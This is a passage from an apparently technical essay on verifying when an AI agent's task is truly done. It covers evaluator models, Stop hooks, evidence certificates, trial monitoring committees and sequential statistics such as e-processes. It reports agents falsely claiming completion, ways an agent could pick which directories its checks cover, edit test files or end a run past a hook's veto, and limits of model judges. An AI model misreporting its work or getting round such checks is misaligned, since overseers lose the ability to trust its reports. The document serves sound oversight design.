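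Such an audit should catch requirements the agent forgot, because a requirement with no evidence beside it stands out. It is less likely to catch requirements the agent misunderstood, because the agent also writes the checklist. If the agent thinks "all the files" means all the files with tests, the checklist will contain that narrower requirement, with good evidence that the code meets it.

### A second model that reads the transcript

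Claude Code's goal command has another model decide whether the task is finished. The user types the command and a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and the agent starts work with the condition as its instruction. It works until it stops requesting tools, which would normally end the run. (Anthropic's guide calls this whole stretch a turn, though it may contain many of the round trips that the harness counts as turns.) Claude Code then sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default Claude Haiku, to check whether the condition is met. It postpones this check if a helper agent or a background command is still running.

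Each of the evaluator's three verdicts comes with a short reason. After "not yet met", the agent keeps working, using the reason as guidance. After "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved. After "impossible", it clears the goal and records a failure with the reason. The loop can also end without a verdict. If the agent replies several times in a row without using a tool, Claude Code hands control back to the user with the goal still open. An error that the user has to fix, such as an exhausted credit balance, clears the goal with a warning. A goal can therefore be inactive without having been met.

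The evaluator can't run commands or open files, but it sees the output of the agent's commands, which makes an invented test result easier to spot. However, the agent chooses which commands to run. If it searches for the old library's name in every directory except billing, the output accurately shows no matches, and "met" is a reasonable verdict on that output. To avoid the mistake, the evaluator would have to notice, somewhere in two days of conversation, which directories the command covered.

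Anthropic says these checks typically cost a negligible amount compared with the main work. But the evaluator has limited independence, because it reads the agent's account of the work and, by default, comes from the same family of models. Advani's model judges, which also read only transcripts, were not much better than chance at recognizing false completions. A precise condition makes the evaluator's job easier than theirs, especially if it names the command to run and the expected output.

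The coding agent OpenHands has a similar command. According to OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop*, a second model, the judge, searches the transcript after each run for evidence such as file contents and test results. If the harness can't parse the judge's reply, it counts the goal as incomplete. This is a sensible default because a judge that malfunctions this way wastes some turns but can't close an unfinished task.

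VentureBeat reports that two popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit, allow independent evaluation but leave the developer to define the critic and write the logic that ends the loop. Google's kit includes a ready-made looping component, but the developer must still specify when to leave the loop. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that OpenAI and Anthropic had released the same command within days of each other with "entirely different conclusions about who gets to declare 'done.'" He thinks the model doing the work is the worst judge of it.

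### A second model that operates the product

A judge that can use the finished product doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of it. Anthropic tested this in an experiment with a game-making tool, described in *Harness design for long-running application development*. A single agent spent 20 minutes and $9 and produced a game that didn't respond to its controls. The full harness, which included an evaluator, took six hours and $200 to produce a playable one.

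The evaluator opened the application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and tested the server and the contents of the database. A sprint failed if it scored below the minimum on any criterion. In one sprint, the evaluator found three faults. A tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. The delete key didn't remove a selected character, because the code required two selections and a click made only one. The server also read the word "reorder" in a request as an ID number. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, report that a fault of this kind had passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, so a judge reading the transcript would have seen only the passing tests.

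The evaluator needed a lot of adjustment to become this strict. Besides excusing real faults, early versions tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Sometimes they noted a bug but deferred it instead of requiring a repair. The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments they disagreed with, and rewrote the instructions to correct them, repeating this several times. Anthropic found this much easier than making a builder critical of its own work. The tuned evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features. Because its standards came from one engineer's corrections, it probably also overlooks whatever that engineer overlooks.

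After dropping the sprints for Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer had the evaluator check the application only after the builder had finished. Anthropic judged the evaluator unnecessary overhead on tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a run that built a music production program, the evaluator first found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In its second check, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The specification had asked for these features, but the builder had handed over the program without them.

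That run cost $124.70 and took nearly four hours. The three checks accounted for $10.39, about 8% of the cost, and 25 minutes of the time. The building rounds that followed the first two checks cost another $42.77, so most of the extra expense went to finishing the work, which somebody would have had to pay for anyway.

Whether a check is worth its price also depends on what a missed fault would cost. If q is the share of submissions that are wrong, d the share of those that the evaluator detects, and L the loss from an undetected fault, then a check that costs c pays for itself when

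q × d × L > c

ignoring the cost of false rejections. At $3.50 per check, with d = 50% and L = $1,000, the evaluator is worth using if more than 0.7% of submissions are wrong. A model can be quite reliable and still not meet that standard. Anthropic's "overhead" is a reasonable verdict on demonstration programs, but it wouldn't apply to the billing scripts.

A judge that tests a product by using it will also miss any flaw it can't perceive. Claude could set the tempo and add a melody in the music program, but it couldn't hear the result. People who listened found that the program worked well but the music was poor.

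The comparison with a single agent can't isolate the evaluator's effect, so the experiment is stronger evidence that such an evaluator finds real faults than that it improves the finished work by a particular amount. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that a separate grader with a written rubric raised task success by up to 10 percentage points in internal tests on generating structured files, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. That is the best case, so the typical gain was presumably smaller. Osmani also reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the Claude Code team's code. A team that works this way should watch especially for errors that the writing and reviewing models share.

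### A fixed program

A program checks only what its author wrote it to check, so an agent can pass it with work that is wrong in any respect it doesn't test. It usually takes little effort to run but a lot to write. Its author's errors also carry over into it, so tests written by the agent doing the work add little independence.

For migrations, Osmani recommends differential tests, which run the old and new systems on the same inputs and compare the results. The bill comparison in the migration's criteria is one example. These tests are very useful because the old system supplies the expected results, so nobody has to predict what the agent might misunderstand. However, they also preserve the old system's mistakes unless somebody keeps a list of approved differences.

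In Claude Code, a developer can use a Stop hook to let such a program block the agent from finishing. The harness runs this hook whenever the agent is about to finish. The goal command is a Stop hook that consults a model, but a Stop hook can also run a script. On Sunday, the script can search the whole code base for the old library and run the bill comparison itself, regardless of what the agent chose to look at. If the script finds a problem, it keeps the agent from finishing, and the agent receives the reason as its next instruction. A hook in the settings also applies to every session those settings cover, while a goal lasts for only one session.

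According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code overrides the script's veto after eight consecutive continuations, and the count restarts each time the agent uses a tool. An agent that keeps replying without using a tool can therefore end the run while the check still fails. The hook doesn't run when a user interrupts the agent, and an error in the connection to the model triggers a different hook that can't block anything. The company should therefore take the task's status from the script's last result rather than from the fact that the run ended.

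Codex also has Stop hooks, so users can add a check even though the agent normally closes its own goal. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Hooks* listed scripts as the only working type of hook; Codex skipped hooks that consulted a model or an agent. Codex also skips any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. This prevents an agent from substituting a weaker hook, but the edited hook doesn't block anything until it is reviewed. The agent must also be unable to change the tests that the script runs. Anthropic recommends a separate hook that blocks edits to test files while the agent is repairing code.

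### Evidence-Carrying Termination

When a task ends in an answer, a program often can't check that answer without already having the correct one. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) has the agent supply its evidence in a form that a program can check. The method, Evidence-Carrying Termination, has four parts.

Suppose the accountant asks how much more the company billed in March than in February. The contract, which the agent doesn't write during the run, lists what a complete answer must contain. Here it requires one number, the difference between the two monthly totals, which must be correct to the cent and based on one record from each month. It also lists the calculations the agent may use.

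The ledger holds a receipt for each tool call. The receipt identifies the call and records whether it succeeded and which company and month the result covers. It also contains hashes of the request and the response. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it almost certainly changes if the data does.

To finish, the agent submits a certificate that lists the value of each required item, the receipts that support it, and the calculation that connects the two. An entry might read, "The difference is $1,200, from receipts 4 and 7, by subtraction." The certificate also includes hashes of the task description and the ledger, so the agent can't reuse it for another task or after the ledger has changed.

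A fixed program then checks the certificate. It confirms that the hashes match and that no required item is missing. Each receipt must exist, come from a successful call, and cover the right company and month. Finally, in the step called replay, the program subtracts the two totals itself and compares the result with the agent's. If C is the certificate, E the ledger and R the contract, the decision is

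V(C, E, R) = complete if every required claim passes every check, and otherwise continue

If the agent had cited January's receipt instead of February's, the program would not close the task, even if the subtraction were correct. The program also does not close the task if it has an error itself.

### Testing the certificates

Liu tested the method on computer-generated tasks such as looking up a value, adding up a group or comparing two periods. The main test used 36 tasks. Each appeared once without a fault and eight times with a different fault each time, such as a missing item, a result from the wrong period or a reference to a nonexistent receipt. None of the 288 faulty cases should have been closed.

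| Who decides | Unsafe closings (of 288 faulty cases) | Refusals (of 36 sound cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| Critic core, the decision rules of an existing system | 252 | 0 |
| A model that reads the full record | 56 | 18 |
| A program that knows the right answers | 144 | 0 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 0 |

The headline comparison, 0 against 252, is less impressive than it looks because the critic core decided every case through built-in shortcuts, never consulted a model, and made the same number of errors on all 36 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the full record, is a better comparison. It wrongly closed 19% of the faulty cases and refused to close half of the sound ones. But it is well behind current models, so these rates are little guide to how a stronger judge would do.

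An unsafe closing in this study also isn't always a false completion. The program that knew the right answers closed 144 faulty cases, presumably because half of the faults damaged the evidence but left the answer correct. The accountant might accept a correct number that cites the wrong receipt, but an auditor wouldn't. Neither would anyone who has to rely on the same agent next month, when using the wrong receipt may produce a wrong number.

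The perfect score mostly confirms that the program does what Liu designed it to do, because Liu chose faults that matched its checks. When Liu switched off the check for missing items, the program closed all 36 cases with a missing item. Without replay, it closed all 36 in which the agent had altered a value. Some checks overlapped. For example, when the check on references was off, another check still caught every forged receipt.

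A second test let agents continue after a refusal. It used new tasks and ran each one three times from a sound starting position and three times from an incomplete one. Liu excluded two of the 24 tasks in advance because they tested a different question, which left 66 runs from each starting position. This time the critic core worked inside its usual controller, which could make one attempt to recover when the agent was stuck.

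| Who decides | Unsupported closings (of 66 incomplete starts) | Supported completions (of all 132 runs) | Refusals (of 66 sound starts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic core with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| A model that reads the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The certificates eliminated 40 unsupported closings but added only five supported completions. All 66 sound starts ended well under both methods, so by subtraction the certificates led to 31 supported completions from incomplete starts, against 26 for the controller. The other 35 certificate runs from incomplete starts ended with the task still open. Preventing an agent from closing unfinished work gives it a chance to finish, but it must still be able to finish within its limits, which here were four decisions and three further tool calls.

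Compared with the controller, the certificates added an average of 0.9 decisions per run, nearly doubling the number. They also added 4,653 tokens, 2.3 seconds and about a quarter of a cent. These amounts are small, but so were the tasks, and a contract for a two-day migration would take far more work to write than to check.

Liu also tried three kinds of fault that were not in the first test. The certificates allowed no unsupported closings in 18 runs, and the controller allowed six. This is mildly encouraging, but these faults also broke the contract, and real tasks can go wrong in ways that no contract covers. Zero errors on 22 tasks is compatible with a fairly high error rate. Even if the tasks were a random sample of the work the reader cares about, the method could fail on up to 13% of such tasks and still have a 5% chance of making no errors on these 22.

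The method's largest weakness is that it depends on a correct contract and an accurate ledger. If the migration's contract left out the billing scripts, the program would still certify the conversion of 280 files, and the evidence would show no errors. If the software that writes the receipts recorded a failed call as successful, the hashes would still match. Liu states both limits and claims only that the recorded evidence supports the answer, not that the answer is true. The method also can't express a requirement such as "the code is easy to read", because replay covers only a fixed list of calculations.

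### The people affected by the result

Affected users see the real outcome and make few of the same errors as the agent. The accountant, for example, can discover that no bills went out without needing a transcript or a certificate. In Advani's data, false completions were rare in tasks where the simulated customer could check the result, although those tasks also differed from the others in other ways.

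Each user sees only part of the outcome, and may see it late. The accountant learns nothing before the first of the month, and a customer whose own bill is correct can't tell whether others received theirs. Silence is particularly weak evidence here, since customers who receive no bill are unlikely to complain. The user also has to check the work and suffers the harm if it is wrong. User confirmation is therefore most useful when the effect is immediate and the user is already watching for it, as on a support call. Another system can sometimes confirm the result instead. For example, a bank can reject a malformed payment file within seconds, though accepting the file doesn't prove that the amounts are right.

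### A responsible person

The engineer can open any file, demand more evidence and recognize a requirement that nobody wrote down. No other candidate can do all of this, and the engineer also answers for the decision afterward. But an engineer with 300 converted files to review may read the agent's summary and open only a few of the files. A decision based on that summary repeats the agent's errors, even when the engineer makes it. People are also inconsistent, as METR found with the project maintainers.

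The main drawback of having a person close tasks is the time it takes. Osmani writes that a developer without automated verification can run only one or two agents at once, because they have to check everything. With it, they can run dozens or even hundreds. A developer running that many has little attention for each decision to close a task, and should reserve it for the decisions a program can't make. Brownell likewise recommends the automatic loop for work with a verifiable end state and a human decision for work that needs design judgment.

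### Data monitoring committees

Medical researchers have long taken the stopping decision away from the people who do the work. The doctors who run a clinical trial and its sponsors usually hope the treatment succeeds. If they saw the results accumulate, they might stop when the results looked favorable, or change which patients they enrolled. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians. At planned points, a statistician shows the committee the results for each treatment group, which the investigators normally don't see. The committee then recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

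The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the 1980s shows why this can matter. Doctors were giving heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Patients entered the main comparison only after a drug had suppressed their irregular heartbeats, so the treatment had worked by the measure their own doctors could see. In April 1989, the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. In the first published results, 56 of the 730 patients who took them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 who took a placebo. The board could detect this difference because it saw deaths in both groups, but a doctor with a few dozen patients could hardly have done so.

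An agent's judge can likewise have evidence that the agent lacks, such as the two hidden months of bills. The committee's discretion is also worth copying. When a trial should go on, the committee usually says only that, because revealing the interim results would influence the people running the trial. Claude Code's evaluator gives a reason with every refusal, which helps the agent fix its work but also shows it what the evaluator will accept. A company could give the agent reasons when it fails a visible check and report only pass or fail for the hidden ones, though even those results reveal a little each time.

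Committees generally advise, and the sponsor decides. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large trial, mostly in the United States. The trial's monitoring board told the company and US health agencies that the figure might rest on outdated data, and one of the agencies made the concern public. Within days, the company published a figure of 76%. The board could contradict the announcement because it had seen the data, but it couldn't stop the company from making it. Similarly, a judge whose refusals the harness can override can object to closing a task but can't prevent it.

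A committee also depends on what the trial records. Even independent members can't weigh a side effect that investigators don't report. Sponsors often choose and pay the members, which can compromise their independence. And an independent decision to stop doesn't correct the exaggerated treatment effects that Bassler and colleagues found in trials stopped early.

The analogy is weakest on timing and scale. A committee meets a few times over several years and has results from hundreds or thousands of patients. An agent's judge may rule on a single piece of work dozens of times in a weekend, so its errors have many more chances to add up.

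### Matching the authority to the task

A company can let several authorities each veto the closing of a task. Each added veto reduces the chance of accepting wrong work but also sends back more correct work. In Liu's first test, the model that read the full record would have sent back half of all correct answers if it had held a veto. It is usually better to start with a program that the agent can't edit, and add a model or a person for the criteria that the program can't check.

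The decision should also depend on whether anyone can undo a mistake. In the migration, the company can restore the old code at any time, so the script may close the conversion once every automatic check passes and the engineer has read the sample of files. The company can't fully take back bills after sending them to customers, so the accountant should approve the first monthly run before the system sends any bills, even though the script has already compared three months of past bills.

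| Cost of a wrong closing | Can someone undo it? | How well can a program check the result? | Who should close the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes, easily | Well or badly | The working agent, while a person inspects a random sample later |
| Moderate | Yes | It covers every criterion | A program that the agent can't edit |
| Moderate | Yes | It covers some criteria, and the rest show up in use | The program, with a veto for a second model that operates the product |
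| Moderate | Yes | Badly, because the criteria call for taste or judgment | The person who asked for the work |
| High | Yes, if someone notices in time | Well, except for effects that appear later | A named person, provisionally, until the affected users confirm the result |
| High | No | Well | A named person, before the irreversible step, and only after the program passes |
| High | No | Badly | A named person who examines the work directly, with a second reviewer who did not take part in it |

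## Setting the number of checks and the errors they allow

A verifier will usually check the work more than once, and every check gives wrong work another chance to pass. The company can still keep the overall risk below a limit, α, that it chooses in advance. If α is 5% and the work is wrong, the chance that the series of checks will close the task is at most 5%. Some methods require a fixed number of checks, while others let the company check as often as it likes but require somewhat more evidence before closing the task.

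### A fixed number of looks

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowance equally among the checks. With ten checks and α = 5%, each check may accept wrong work at most 0.5% of the time. The chance that at least one check accepts wrong work is never greater than the sum of the checks' separate chances, so the total stays within 5% even if the checks tend to make the same errors. If the verifier gives a score, the developer can raise the pass mark until the false acceptance rate is low enough. If it answers only yes or no, its false acceptance rate limits the number of checks. At a rate of 1%, the company can run at most five checks.

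Dividing the allowed error by the number of checks can be stricter than necessary when successive scores are similar. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an alternative for image generators, which build a picture over many steps. A monitor checks each step for signs that the picture copies one from the training data. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole run at or below α, the monitor's designer can allow an error of α/T at each of T steps. Alternatively, the designer can take the highest score from each of a set of harmless runs and use those scores to set a limit that at most a share α of harmless runs will exceed.

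Medical researchers who plan to test their data several times use group sequential designs. As the documentation for the statistics program Stata explains, they fix the analyses, or "looks", in advance and calculate thresholds that keep the false-positive rate over all the looks below a chosen limit. According to SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, Pocock's 1977 method uses the same threshold at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 method starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it. The table shows the p-value needed to stop at each of three equally spaced looks when the limit on the overall false-positive rate is 2.5%. The last column comes from an example in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

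| Look | Bonferroni | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83% | 1.10% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 1.10% | 0.71% |
| 3 | 0.83% | 1.10% | 2.25% |

Pocock's threshold is looser than Bonferroni's because the looks share data. O'Brien and Fleming reserve most of the allowed error for the last look. In the example, the largest possible trial needs 1.6% more patients than a trial with a single look, and if the drug works as well as planned, the average trial needs about 20% fewer. An older rule is easier to remember. It allows a trial to stop early only if the p-value is below 0.1%, and course slides from the University of Washington (2023) attribute it to Haybittle and Peto. By Bonferroni's arithmetic, four such early looks use at most 0.4 points of a 5% allowance and leave 4.6 points for the final test.

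These designs are awkward if a look comes late or someone adds one. Lan and DeMets (1983) therefore start from the errors instead of the thresholds. Their error spending function, as SAS describes it, determines how much of the allowed error the trial may use by each stage, and the statistician derives each threshold from that amount. The number of looks can change during the trial, provided nobody uses the results so far to decide when to look.

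A company could use any of these designs to check finished work in batches, for example by comparing bills with the originals in three rounds of random sampling and testing all the bills sampled so far after each round. Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds don't suit an agent that submits a new version after every rejection, because the looks no longer share data. McPherson's threshold of 1.07% keeps the total error at 5% over ten looks at one drug trial, but with ten unrelated wrong versions, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 10%. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.5% per look keeps the total error to at most 5% in both cases.

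### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes tests in which the number of observations depends on the results. Wald developed one of these, the sequential probability ratio test, for industrial quality control. The user chooses two error rates, which set two limits, and the test adds up evidence until it reaches one of them.

Suppose a model reviewer accepts correct work 90% of the time and incorrect work 20% of the time, and its random errors are independent from one reading to the next. The company will tolerate a 1% chance of closing incorrect work and a 10% chance of sending back correct work. Each verdict multiplies the odds that the work is correct by the probability of that verdict if the work is correct, divided by its probability if the work is incorrect. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

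| | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer accepts | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | +1.504 |
| The reviewer rejects | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | −2.079 |
| Limit for closing the task | (1 − 0.1) / 0.01 = 90 | +4.500 |
| Limit for sending the work back | 0.1 / (1 − 0.01) = 0.101 | −2.293 |

After a acceptances and r rejections, the score is 1.504a − 2.079r. Starting from zero, three acceptances in a row give 4.512, just enough to close the task. Two rejections in a row give −4.159 and send the work back. A single rejection gives −2.079, which is above the lower limit, but it raises the number of acceptances needed to close the task from three to five. Earlier acceptances offset later rejections, so after two acceptances and two rejections the score is −1.151 and the harness needs another reading.

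Wald's limits are approximations, because the score usually jumps past a limit instead of reaching it exactly. Working through the possible sequences of readings shows that the test closes 0.9% of wrong work and sends back 3.2% of right work, so both error rates are within the allowance. The test needs an average of 3.9 readings when the work is right and 2.6 when it is wrong.

In a simpler plan that also works here, the harness could ask for up to five readings, close the task on the fourth acceptance and send the work back on the second rejection. This plan closes 0.7% of wrong work but sends back 8.1% of right work. It needs an average of 4.3 readings for right work and 2.5 for wrong work. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test can match or improve on both error rates of Wald's test with fewer observations on average. Their proof doesn't rule out a test that allows more errors of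 one kind and needs fewer readings.

The harness must freeze the version before the first reading and reset the score to zero after any edit. Otherwise, if the agent edits the code after two acceptances, one more acceptance closes a version that the reviewer has read only once, and a wrong version has a 20% chance of passing a single reading. With the reset, the 1% limit applies to each version separately, so over ten wrong versions the risk of closing one is about 9%. To keep the total at 1%, the company can allow each of the ten versions a 0.1% risk, which raises the requirement from three acceptances in a row to five.

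### E-processes and Ville's inequality

Wald's guarantee depends on following the plan until the score reaches a limit. An e-process allows any plan, including pausing the checks and resuming them later. It starts at 1 and never falls below 0, and if the hypothesis under test is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops. For closing a task, the hypothesis is "the work is not finished". The e-process is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against this hypothesis at odds that are fair, or worse than fair, if it is true. If the gambler becomes rich, the hypothesis is probably false.

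Ville's inequality puts a number on this. If Eₜ is the e-process after t checks and the work is not finished, then

P(Eₜ reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 1/α. The expected fortune on stopping is at least 1/α times the probability of ever reaching 1/α. By definition it is also at most 1, so that probability can't exceed α. A harness that closes the task only at 1/α therefore keeps the probability of error at or below α "regardless of when or how often" someone looks, as *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) puts it.

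The ratios in Wald's test form an e-process. If the work is wrong, each reading multiplies the evidence by 4.5 with probability 0.2 and by 0.125 with probability 0.8, which averages 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 1. With α = 1%, the harness closes the task when the evidence reaches 100. Three acceptances in a row bring it to only 91, so this rule requires a fourth, but it needs no lower limit and lets the harness keep taking readings indefinitely.

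The company doesn't need to know the reviewer's exact rates either. If the reviewer accepts wrong work less than 20% of the time, the average multiplier falls below 1 and the guarantee still holds. If it accepts right work less than the assumed 90% of the time, closing a task takes longer but is no less safe.

The threshold 1/α is often stricter than necessary. In this example, the chance of ever closing wrong work is about 0.3%, not 1%, because the evidence rises in large steps and overshoots 100. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook by Ramdas and Wang, says this overshoot is why the inequality can be loose, while *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice. Both can be right because smaller steps overshoot less. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a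 lower threshold for someone who commits to a maximum number of looks. They can stop earlier, but if they continue past the maximum, the error rate may exceed α.

Sometimes the false acceptance rate follows from the structure of the task and doesn't have to be measured. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a reviewer tests a claim by checking one of its requirements, picked uniformly at random, which bounds the chance that a false claim passes. Because the proof uses an e-process, the reviewer can choose later checks based on earlier ones and stop at any time.

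Similarly, if at least 20 of the migration's 300 files are unconverted, a randomly chosen file is converted with probability at most 280/300, so each converted file the checker finds multiplies the evidence against that hypothesis by 300/280. After 44 in a row, the evidence passes 20, which is enough to close at α = 5%. This holds only if the agent can't predict which files the checker will pick. Random checks are a poor way to rule out a single unconverted file, because that would take 898 picks with repetition, and the checker could inspect all 300 instead.

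### Evidence about a task instead of a version

Most agents revise their work between checks, so the harness would have to start collecting evidence again for each version. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) avoids this by instead testing the hypothesis that this agent and verifier can't produce a reliable answer to the task at all. With α = 10%, the paper's rule releases an answer on at most 10% of such tasks.

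Before deployment, they run the agent on similar tasks, have a stronger checker find the wrong answers, and keep those that nevertheless scored well. This gives a pool of n deceptive failures. In deployment, each new answer with score Sₜ gets a p-value:

pₜ = (1 + number of pool scores at least as high as Sₜ) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few known failures looked this good. A betting function turns each p-value into a multiplier, which is larger for smaller p-values and averages at most 1 on hopeless tasks. The product of the multipliers is the e-process, and the rule releases the current answer when the product reaches 1/α.

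When Cho and Sun included every wrong answer in the pool, even obviously bad ones, mediocre scores looked high by comparison, which made the p-values too small. They therefore kept only the top 55% of the scores, the loosest cutoff that passed a test on separate data.

They tried the rule on short Python problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024. The model wrote ten programs in sequence for each problem. The rule used the number of visible tests, out of 30, that each program passed, and 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was right. On 30 of the problems, none of the ten programs was right. The table compares their rule at α = 10% with three others.

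| Rule for releasing | Released, 30 unsolved problems | Released, 148 solved problems | Wrong share of releases on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model seems confident | 77% | 78% | 12% |
| The score is high and has stopped changing | 23% | 93% | 3% |
| One p-value is 10% or less | 0% | 0% | none released |
| The e-process reaches 10 | 0% | 77% | 0% |

The third rule never released anything because the verifier was too weak. Of the 170 failures in the pool, 24 had passed all the visible tests, so even a perfect score had a p-value of 25/171, or 14.6%. The e-process could combine several perfect scores, each of which multiplied the evidence by about 1.56, so six were enough for a release. Releases therefore came later, after an average of six programs instead of two. Zero errors on 30 problems is encouraging but still compatible with a true error rate of up to 9.5%.

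The guarantee doesn't cover wrong answers to problems that the agent could have solved. At α = 5%, one of the 110 answers released on solved problems was wrong. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of released answers that are wrong, because that share also depends on how many tasks are hopeless. At α = 5%, the rule released answers on 74% of the solved problems. At that rate, Cho and Sun's formula implies that up to 6% of released answers come from hopeless tasks if half of all tasks are hopeless, and up to 38% if 90% are.

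### E-valuator

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, December 2025, revised May 2026) uses similar statistics to recognize a failing run before it ends. The method needs past runs in which a verifier scored every step and someone recorded whether the final answer was right. It randomly divides these runs into two equal groups.

On one half, it trains a simple classifier for each step t to predict from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. The classifier's output and the overall success rate give an estimate of

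Mₜ = (probability of these scores if the run fails) / (probability of these scores if the run succeeds)

On the other half, E-valuator records the highest Mₜ reached in each successful run. It then picks a threshold c from these maxima, high enough that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share α of successful runs will ever exceed it. In deployment, it flags a run the first time Mₜ exceeds c.

If Mₜ were exact, it would be an e-process and the threshold could be 1/α. Because Mₜ is only an estimate, the method needs the second half of the data. Sadhuka and colleagues also tested a rule that applied a version of Ville's threshold to the estimated ratios, and it exceeded its error allowance on four of six datasets.

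The six datasets covered mathematics (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and general knowledge, medicine and other subjects (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools, worked on three of the datasets, and Claude Haiku 3.5 was the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4 worked on the other three by reasoning, and a small specialized model scored each step. E-valuator kept false alarms within the allowance on all six, and of the methods that did so, it generally caught the most failing runs.

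On HotpotQA with an allowance of 40%, E-valuator flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. The verifier's raw scores, without calibration, flagged 84% of failing runs and 60% of successful ones. Calibrating a threshold for the raw scores reduced these figures to 36% and 12%, so much of E-valuator's advantage comes from the estimated ratio.

These results show that the statistics work, but few companies would accept an allowance of 40%. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, and all the models have since had several successors. On MATH, ending flagged runs early saved only 16% of the tokens and reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%.

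### Turning a false-alarm limit into a closing rule

E-valuator's main guarantee limits how often it flags successful runs, but not how often it fails to flag bad ones. On HotpotQA, it did not flag 22% of the failing runs, so a company that closed every unflagged task would have closed those too. A rule for closing tasks has to limit the rate of unflagged failures instead.

Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can do this by swapping the hypotheses. The user then inverts the ratio, so that high values favor success, and sets the threshold from the highest values that failed runs reached. The harness should apply this rule only when the agent claims completion, because the classifier predicts whether a run will end well, and a migration that looks promising at file 50 still has 250 files to go.

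The company also needs enough failed runs for calibration. If it sets the threshold at the highest value among n failed runs, the threshold is too low only if all n fall below the value that a share α of failures would exceed. The chance of this is (1 − α)ⁿ, so n must satisfy

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For α = δ = 5% this gives 58.4, so the company needs at least 59 failed runs.

| Limit on closing wrong work (α) | Chance that the limit fails (δ) | Failed runs needed |
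|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 1% | 1% | 459 |

With 59 failed runs in the sample, a task closes only if its evidence is stronger than that of every one of them, so one failed run with convincing evidence can block nearly all closings. With 93 failed runs, the threshold can drop to the second-highest value. The two risks also add up, so with α = δ = 5%, the overall chance of closing wrong work could be as high as 10%. Sadhuka and colleagues keep the total at 5% by setting α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%, which would raise the minimum number of failed runs from 59 to 116.

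These numbers cover only the half of the data that sets the threshold. An agent that fails one run in ten would have to complete about 1,200 labelled runs to supply 59 failures to each half. That is not feasible for a two-day migration, though a company with thousands of similar support calls could do it. The failures should also resemble those that will occur when the rule is in use. Runs that crashed or in which the agent reported failure are easy to recognize, and including them lowers the threshold for the false completions that matter, as happened with Cho and Sun's pool of all wrong answers.

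This calibration is needed even when a verifier's probabilities are accurate on average. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of runs score 0.005 and 1% score 0.5, and both scores equal the true chance of success. Flagging every run that scores below 0.01 would flag about half of all successful runs, rather than the 1% the threshold might suggest, because the low-scoring group is so large that it contains about as many successes as the high-scoring group.

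### Admission to skill registries

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent reads when a task calls for it. Public registries list hundreds of thousands of skills, and some registries test a skill before they list it, by running an agent with and without it. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, November 2026) examines what happens when a registry keeps checking the results until they look good.

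In the simulations, the agent tried each variant of a task twice, once with the skill and once without. The simulations tested useless skills, usually 20,000 times per setting, with up to 600 variants for the sequential tests and a nominal error rate of 5%. A standard t-test after every variant admitted between 20.0% and 34.5% of the useless skills, depending on the setting. Checking a 95% confidence interval after every tenth variant admitted between 9.7% and 19.9%. A single t-test at a sample size fixed in advance admitted about 5%, as did Wald's test. The gates based on betting admitted less than 3.5%.

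The betting gate is an e-process. Let D be 1 if the agent passes a variant only with the skill, −1 if it passes only without it, and 0 if the results are the same. The gate starts with a wealth of 1, and each variant multiplies it by

1 + λD/2

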